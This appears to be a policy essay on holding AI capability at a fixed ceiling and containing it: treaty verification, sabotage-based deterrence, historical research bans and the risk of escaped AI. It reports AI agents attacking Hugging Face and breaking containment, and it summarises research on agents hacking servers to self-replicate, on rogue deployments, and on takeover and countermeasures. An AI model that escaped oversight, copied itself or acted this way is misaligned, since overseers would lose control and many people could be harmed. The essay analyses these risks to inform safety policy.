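The treaty would let existing models stay in use, so it would hold capability at roughly the level of the best model that existed when it took effect. Every month of delay before then would raise that level.

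Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, into facilities they had declared. Inspectors would watch the chips in person and through cameras, and measure their power use and network traffic. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could let a company run its existing models but stop it from training new ones. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

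Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Running continuously, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore break the main limit in secret, but only very slowly.

The most controversial part of the draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites or improve AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop methods from improving.

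If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its AI projects or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They could do the same to a country that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters.

The draft's rules for surprise inspections have a serious weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council unanimously approved the inspection. At first, the council would consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Both could still rely on their intelligence agencies and on regular inspections of declared facilities. But surprise inspections matter most for secret facilities, and the two countries most able to build secret facilities could block inspections of them.

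### How long could it last?

In a November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues said they believed their plan would be "technically sufficient" to forestall the development of artificial superintelligence "if implemented today". They warned that advances in AI could make the plan less effective, and AI has changed a great deal since then. They also warned that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

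The draft lets people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. METR's findings at Anthropic make that harder to assume. Inspectors would now have to check what people use existing models for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft, points out in *The Closing Window* that a company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. If the model were dangerous, governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its developer could not prove to a rival country that no copies remained. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a halt much harder or impossible, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are continued algorithmic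 progress, new kinds of AI that need far less computation, and the creation or release of dangerous models, including ones that can operate without people.

How long the limits on training would work depends mainly on the research ban. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, then in less than two years 16 H100s could do in a month what took them two years when the treaty began. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

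*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, advances that would otherwise take about two years would take about 18 years with 10% of the effort and 180 years with 1%. But the remaining researchers would probably concentrate on the most promising ideas. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, the same advances would take about six years with 10% of the effort and 18 years with 1%. They would come sooner if AI systems took over the work of the researchers who left.

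It would also be hard to know whether people were obeying the ban. Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, from automatic code reviews to sting operations. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator has done, awarding them more than $2 billion since 2010. But developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Some of the most important ideas, though, show their value only in large experiments, which would be easier to detect.

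The treaty's head official could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, both the United States and China would have to approve the change. The draft's commentary presents this requirement as a protection against pressure to weaken the limits. It also makes the limits harder to tighten, because either country could veto each reduction if it wanted capability to rise.

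Gan uses a model of two rival countries to describe another reason a pause might break down. At the start, a country six months behind would need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it would have less and less to learn from the leader as the gap closed. But both countries keep building data centres. After two years, the follower could secretly catch up in less than six months, so the leader would have to monitor it much more closely. Eventually the monitoring would cost more than the pause was worth to them. In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If it costs twice as much, no pause is worthwhile even at the start. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much each country values the pause, so they are not forecasts for a real treaty.

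A pause could also make AI development more dangerous if it later broke down. The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China pause progress in AI software but keep adding computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power could grow a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal broke down that year, AI might improve itself about 25 times as fast as it would have without the pause.

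MIRI's draft only partly guards against this, because it would ban research into better chips but let factories keep making existing ones. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing chips and chip factories, so that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. A treaty meant to last for decades would probably need to at least limit the total number of chips.

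Closer inspection would help too. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that countries don't need to wait for tamper-proof monitoring technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies and read their messages, code and records of computer use. This seems practical for known companies, but it would not reveal a secret government project.

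### Could countries deter each other instead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that countries would keep to a moratorium without the threat of force, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban. They recommend a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, or seemed likely to lose control of it, its rivals would disable the project.

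Rivals would begin by spying. They could then secretly sabotage training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and bomb them if nothing else worked. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading countries are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it before it was finished.

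Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to attack, because AI improves in many small steps. If both were constantly looking for signs that the other was about to pull ahead, they might start a war by mistake. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is wrong, because nuclear deterrence worked through each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas this plan depends on attacking first.

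Mazarr's argument is stronger against bombing than against covert sabotage. A country that could ruin one important training run might not have to hit hundreds of sites, and Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. But the victim could repair the damage and try again, and if it never learns that it was attacked, the sabotage may delay its project but can't deter it from starting another.

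This sort of deterrence would not hold capability at one level. Its purpose is to stop one country from getting far ahead, so two countries that advanced together might never give each other a reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades".

Mazarr would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and prepare their societies for the harm AI might do. He also wants the United States to keep up with its rivals, and suggests hiding some of its AI infrastructure and spreading it over more places. That might make a sudden attack less tempting, but it would make MIRI's treaty much harder to verify, because inspectors would need to find the chips and gather them into a few known sites.

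### What governments are considering now

Most current proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who numbered 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026), included Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki. They asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and wanted the American government to help create them in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

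After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

In November, Amodei set out a more specific plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

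A wait of that kind would slow progress but not hold capability at one level. Suppose a company makes a much stronger model every six months, and the rule adds a full three months each time. In nine years, the company would make 12 such models instead of 18. The real effect would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models while they waited. The extra months might still be very useful if testers used them to find problems they would otherwise have missed.

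Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None of them is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate AI models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but a company could still have a far more capable model that it never released.

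The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to limiting capability itself. It would place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. In principle, a regulator could use this power to stop growth altogether, although the act seems intended to slow it. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

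An American law would not bind other countries either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, it might take a couple of years for somebody elsewhere to reach the same level. The lead may be different now, but any country that wanted to hold capability at one level for decades would need nearly every other country with advanced AI to cooperate.

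On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He did not propose a particular ceiling on AI capability.

Cooperation between the United States and China, the two most important countries, will be difficult. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes their governments as further apart on AI policy than at any time in the past decade. They also lack the institutions for an agreement. Neither country has a body clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MIRI's draft would require much closer cooperation than they have now, because inspectors from both countries would need to approve individual training runs.

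### Do limits on research ever last?

Four earlier attempts to hold back research show that it is too simple to say nobody can do so for long, a common argument among people who expect a halt on AI to fail.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria altered this way might spread disease. Scientists around the world appear to have complied, even though the moratorium was voluntary. It ended about seven months later, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety guidelines. These still prohibited some of the most dangerous experiments, but the American government relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

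Those rules were harder to enforce than the short moratorium. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to clone the insulin gene and used a piece of bacterial DNA before the government had certified it for such work. The public learned of this only months later.

In October 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. It let some of the affected projects continue, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with a new review system. The pause could not stop work funded by other countries or private donors. Experts later disagreed about whether it should have covered some American-funded research in Wuhan, China. Officials knew about that project and had discussed it with the researchers, so the problem was more a disagreement over what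 the rule covered than a failure to detect the work. MIRI's proposed ban on research that makes AI more capable would cause many similar disagreements.

Human germline editing means changing genes in a way that a person's children can inherit. A European treaty banned it in 1997, and in 2015 an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to create babies this way until the method was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A few scientists abroad had known something about his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

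The norm had lasted about 21 years counting from the European treaty, but only about three counting from the summit. CRISPR, the editing tool he used, dates from 2012, so for most of the longer period few people could have broken the norm. His breach did not end it. Scientists and governments condemned him, and in the next few years nobody else announced the birth of an edited child. A norm can survive a violation that does limited harm, but the harm from violating a treaty against superintelligence might not be limited.

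Limits on nuclear testing have the longest record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and two months later it exploded the most powerful bomb in history. It had clearly kept its weapons programme active during the moratorium.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They have kept to its main prohibition for more than 60 years. France and China did not join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty worked partly because such explosions are usually easy to detect. But in 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern ocean that many experts believe was a secret nuclear test, and no country has admitted to it.

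| Limit | How long it held | What ended or broke it | How visible violations were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | About seven months | Scientists replaced it with guidelines | Hard to see inside an ordinary laboratory |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014 | About three years | The government lifted it | Visible to the funder, but people disputed the definition |
| Norm against human germline editing | About 21 years from the 1997 treaty, or three from the 2015 summit | He Jiankui broke it, but it survived | Hidden from the public until the news came out |
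| Informal halt to nuclear testing, 1958 | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Very visible |
| Ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | More than 60 years so far | Its three original members have kept to it | Usually very visible |

Two of the five limits were short-lived because the people who set them chose to replace them, so they do not show that such limits are bound to fail. Like most current proposals for AI, these two were meant to give people time to write better rules. The ban on atmospheric testing shows that a limit can last for generations. But none of the five had to stop companies from selling better versions of a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. The 1974 moratorium ended before there was a biotechnology industry to object to it.

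The test ban also lasted because it let countries keep testing underground. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests underground after 1963, and their weapons kept improving. In 1974 they agreed to limit each underground test to the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. This agreement is the closest precedent for a limit on training computation, because it allowed an activity but capped its size. During the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, but many seismologists thought the Americans had misread the measurements. The treaty did not come into force until 1990, after the two countries agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

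Even a perfect cap on the size of tests would not have stopped weapons from improving, and a limit on training computation would not stop AI from improving either. The ban on research is supposed to prevent this, but it would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A training run on tens of thousands of chips is difficult to hide, much like an explosion in the atmosphere. Someone testing a better training method on eight chips would be about as hard to detect as He Jiankui was, and would have no reason to announce the result.

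## Would one uncontained system be enough?

Suppose a treaty held everywhere except in one hidden laboratory, or every container held except one. The argument's fourth premise is that this would be enough to end the arrangement, but "enough" can mean three things. One uncontained system could end containment simply by being outside. The failure could be irreversible, if nobody can find and shut down every copy. Or it could lead to catastrophe.

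The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 broke containment, but it was neither irreversible nor catastrophic. The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) says that AI agents had already broken out of containment and into other organisations' computers, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. Permanent containment has already failed if it means that no system ever gets out, but as far as anyone knows, it has held so far if it means that no system gets out and stays out.

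The argument can also rest on a weaker premise than "one is enough". If each escape had an independent 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 50% after 69 escapes. Over an indefinite period, even a small chance per escape is a serious problem if escapes keep happening and the chance does not shrink.

### Escaping a limit and ignoring it

If a capability ceiling is in force, an AI that escapes starts at or below it. The AI has no data centre of its own, and people are looking for it. A system that a government or company builds in breach of the rules may have thousands of chips, a reliable power supply and engineers to repair it. It may also be above the ceiling from the start.

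A developer who breaks the ceiling becomes more dangerous if everyone else obeys it. Suppose a secret project starts level with its rivals and advances at half the usual pace, or about 0.27 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, while everyone else stands still. After three years it would lead by about 0.8 units, more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Without the ceiling, the same project would have fallen behind rivals advancing at the usual pace.

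Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a developer who ignores the rules than for an escaped system. But the developer's data centre has a fixed location, and other countries can threaten the government that protects it. An escaped AI may have no fixed location, and threats may not deter it.

### Copying, money and computing power

METR has described how an AI might spread without human control, which it calls rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on this work and lists what the AI would need to do: earn money, obtain computing power, install copies of itself and keep them running, and adapt when people tried to stop it. If it could do all of this reliably, shutting down a server would no longer be enough to stop it. The copies that were best at hiding or making money would tend to outlast the others. This selection would be weak at first, because copies with the same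 weights differ only in their instructions and memories.

Earning enough money to keep running may not be very hard. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting a chip that can run a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A copy that earned $2 an hour online could pay for itself. A frontier model would need much more hardware, and a cloud company could close its account.

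Air and colleagues, who work with the American organisation Palisade Research, also tested whether AI agents could spread without renting anything. They told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. These agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model called Qwen. Agents running on a small version of Qwen copied their own weights and succeeded in 33% of attempts. In a longer test, this model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

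The test was much easier than spreading across the real internet. The researchers had built each server with one simple flaw and no other defences, equipped it with a suitable chip and told the agent where to find it. They think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in practice. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes another research prototype, a computer virus that runs its AI model on the machines it infects. Such a virus would not need paid computing power, but it would still have to find vulnerable machines with suitable chips.

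An AI that can copy itself may not try to. Air and colleagues cite tests by AISI in which models' success at replicating rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model tried to replicate unprompted. Criminals or spies might launch such an AI deliberately, though. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered criminals who use AI agents a bigger concern than AI getting out of control by itself. Containment can't prevent deliberate misuse if the model's weights are already public.

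METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best assessment of what leading companies' own agents could do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. The companies could withhold information or quietly drop out, so METR may not have seen the worst cases. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and developers have released much stronger models since.

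### When an escape dies out

Whether an escape becomes irreversible depends on whether copies appear faster than defenders remove them. Suppose each copy makes an average of b new copies per day, and defenders shut down each copy at an average rate of d per day. The number of copies tends to grow if b is greater than d, and otherwise the copies eventually die out.

Air and colleagues cite an estimate that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. If a copy lasts ten days on average and produces a new copy once a month, the AI will disappear. If it produces one each week, the AI will tend to spread, but it could still die out early by chance. In a simple model with constant rates, the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out is the daily loss rate divided by the daily copying rate, which here is 0.1 ÷ (1/7), or 70%. If ten copies get out and their fates are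 independent, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

A single escaped copy might therefore often fail to establish itself even when ten would almost certainly succeed. These rates are illustrative and would change during a real escape. Defenders who worked out how the AI spread could remove many copies at once, while the AI might learn to hide better. Each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to set up in Air and colleagues' tests, so the AI would spread far faster than in this example if there were no shortage of suitable machines.

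Ordinary computer viruses also survive the loss of any one machine. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) describes self-replicating AI as a less novel threat than it seems, even though Anthropic warns that it may arrive soon.

### Past the ceiling

Besides running more copies or using better tools, an escaped AI might try to train a model stronger than the ceiling allows. In recursive self-improvement, a model designs and builds its own successor with little human input. Anthropic warned that this could eventually leave people unable to control AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*.

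An escaped AI would find training a model much harder than Anthropic would, because it might have only a few hundred stolen machines scattered across the internet, without the fast connections that training needs. Better training methods would reduce the number of chips it needed, as they would for human developers who exceeded the capability limit.

If the AI had aims of its own, it might also see a stronger successor as a threat. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an AI would have to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI the right aims) before it could trust a stronger model to share its aims. Until then, it might prefer to hide and survive. That would make the escape harder to reverse but less likely to end in catastrophe soon.

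To take over the world, an AI would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others combined. An AI could do terrible harm with much less, for example by disabling hospitals or helping someone make a weapon. People could recover from many such disasters, but they might never regain control from an AI that had overpowered everyone.

Some people who study AI risk suspect that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, one escaped superintelligence would be enough unless people already had another one to oppose it. Even then, people might not be safe, because AI systems that could stop a superintelligence might also be able to take over by joining forces with it.

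The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that a superintelligence would be very difficult to stop because it might use strategies that people could not anticipate, or could not recognise as dangerous while it was carrying them out. He expects that blocking such strategies would take superhuman help, which people might get by combining the work of many weaker AI systems that they trusted. He thinks relying on AI systems that might secretly be cooperating with the superintelligence would be extremely risky.

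Carlsmith is more hopeful about weaker systems, because this problem disappears if people can recognise every strategy an AI might use. Developers would still have to check enough of the AI's actions and respond in time. He warns that an AI about as capable as a person overall could be far better at some things, so a ceiling set at "human level" might still allow strategies nobody would notice. He is mainly discussing AI that developers still control, but the same reasoning applies to an escaped AI, which is easier to stop if people can understand what it is doing.

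### What an escaped AI would face

At a fixed capability level, an escaped AI would be no cleverer than the AIs people used to hunt it, and its hunters would have far more computers. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer notes that an escaped AI might have to gather computing power from many different devices, while an AI that people used against it could have whole data centres. The escaped AI would therefore start in a weak position, even if it had the same weights as the AIs hunting it.

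People trying to catch an escaped model could rely on other AI systems only if those systems were on their side. A government that relied on copies of the escaped model would be taking a serious risk, even though agents with the same weights do not always cooperate, as the refusals during the attack on Hugging Face showed. Using several models from different developers would be safer, ideally ones that people had studied for a long time. A fixed capability level would give researchers time to study them.

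People would also have to identify the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior officials advising the American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack. An AI's attack might look like the work of a hostile government, and a country that wrongly blamed another could start a war.

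AI companies seem poorly prepared. According to the organisation Guidelight AI Standards, cited in SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, few leading developers have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control, though some may have secret plans. Developers have also stopped treating replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for a higher level of protection but has since removed it. OpenAI now treats it as a research topic, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

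### Could governments stop an AI that had spread worldwide?

Vermeer considers what the United States could do by itself, at short notice, if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He examines electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet and using specialised AI, and finds that none would be reliable.

The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold. Power grids would probably suffer more than data centres, so the attack might do more harm to people than to the AI.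 Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. But the internet has no off switch, because its designers built it to keep working when parts fail. One approach, disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, might be feasible because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Websites would stop loading for most people after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

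Cutting physical connections would be more thorough, but there are over 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy without using the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work, though still speculative. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another type would find and delete the rogue AI. This second type would need enough freedom to beat a capable opponent, but the more freedom it had, the harder it would be for people to control. If they lost control of it, they would have two rogue AI systems to deal with.

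Vermeer concludes that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand and that preventing such a crisis is extremely important. His pessimism applies only to the case he assumes, in which the AI has already spread worldwide. He leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would often be better when people know where the AI is. His findings therefore support the claim that an escape can become irreversible, without showing that every escape will.

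*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers a society that could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm. Premise 4 would then be false at every capability level. Even freely available AI would no longer threaten humanity's survival, and people could stop a company or government from using AI to seize power. Vermeer's results suggest that the world is far from having such defences.

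How plausible premise 4 is depends on how capable the escaped system is compared with everything around it:

| Escaped system | Is the escape irreversible? | Does it lead to catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A model like those that escaped in 2026 | Probably not, if people notice early and the weights are not public | Unlikely from any one escape, but the risk adds up |
| A model as good as experts at most things, with many equally good models hunting it | Quite possibly, since it could hide and pay its way | Possible, but it would have many equal opponents |
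| A system far above every other | Almost certainly | Likely, if its aims conflict with human survival |

A capability ceiling that held would rule out the last row. But the first row will become less reassuring even if models stay the same, because suitable chips will become cheaper and more common.

### Does delaying a disaster make it worse?

If premise 4 is true and an escape is bound to happen eventually, good containment might only ensure that the system that escapes is more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a general version of this argument in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it will not prevent her fall but will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

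Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Conclusion: people should not adopt these safety measures.

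Cappelen and colleagues define "failure" as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, so none of the escapes in 2026 comes close. They offer the argument as a puzzle, apparently sound reasoning that leads to a very implausible conclusion, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They don't apply it to safety measures in general. Aircraft maintenance checklists, for example, do not obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time.

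Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, while causing damage does not. If AI helped with safety, its ability to protect and its ability to harm might stay roughly balanced, but even a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

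People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues, who give containment as an example of mitigation, reply that some harm cannot be undone and that mitigation can also delay failure, which would make the failure worse. But they accept that handles fixed to the rock could make a fall both less likely and less harmful, and that the climber might then be better off despite climbing higher.

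Cappelen and colleagues use the term "holists" for people who look beyond the first failure. One holist reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb. They take another example more seriously, in which a terrorist is certain to destroy a town and a city, but someone can still save the village he plans to attack first. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack larger. They doubt that AI resembles this case, because a final AI catastrophe is not certain.

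The reply about learning seems stronger than they acknowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic improved their security after escapes that killed nobody, so people can learn from failures before a disaster happens. The escape in September shows that this learning is imperfect.

A simple calculation shows that the first premise matters most. Suppose a failure now would do one unit of damage, and rising capability increases that damage by half each year. If the yearly chance of failure is h, the expected damage from a first failure within ten years is the sum of h × (1 − h)^(t − 1) × 1.5^(t − 1) for each year t from 1 to 10. If capability stays fixed, the factor of 1.5 becomes 1.

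| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage if capability rises | Expected damage if capability is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 0.10 |

When capability is rising, reducing the yearly risk of failure from 50% to 40% does more harm than good, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. Failure within ten years is still almost certain, but it tends to come later and do more damage. Reducing the risk to 1% helps, because the chance of getting through those ten years without a failure is then about 90%. Over a much longer period, even a 1% risk would lead to more expected damage than a 50% risk if capability kept rising at this rate. A safety measure that only delays failure is therefore most useful if people use the extra time, for example to learn how to build AI that does not need containing.

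Fixing capability removes most of the problem. It makes the third premise false, because AI that fails later is no more powerful than AI that fails sooner. In the example, the climber stands on a ledge four feet up and will not climb higher, so chalk only helps her stay there. Better containment then reduces the expected damage at every level of risk. The argument against safety measures now supports limiting capability first, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

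The third premise could become true again in other ways. The same model could do more damage after 30 years if hospitals, banks and armies had come to depend on it. After a long period without accidents, governments could also decide that the ceiling was unnecessary. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding, which speeds up work on more dangerous AI.
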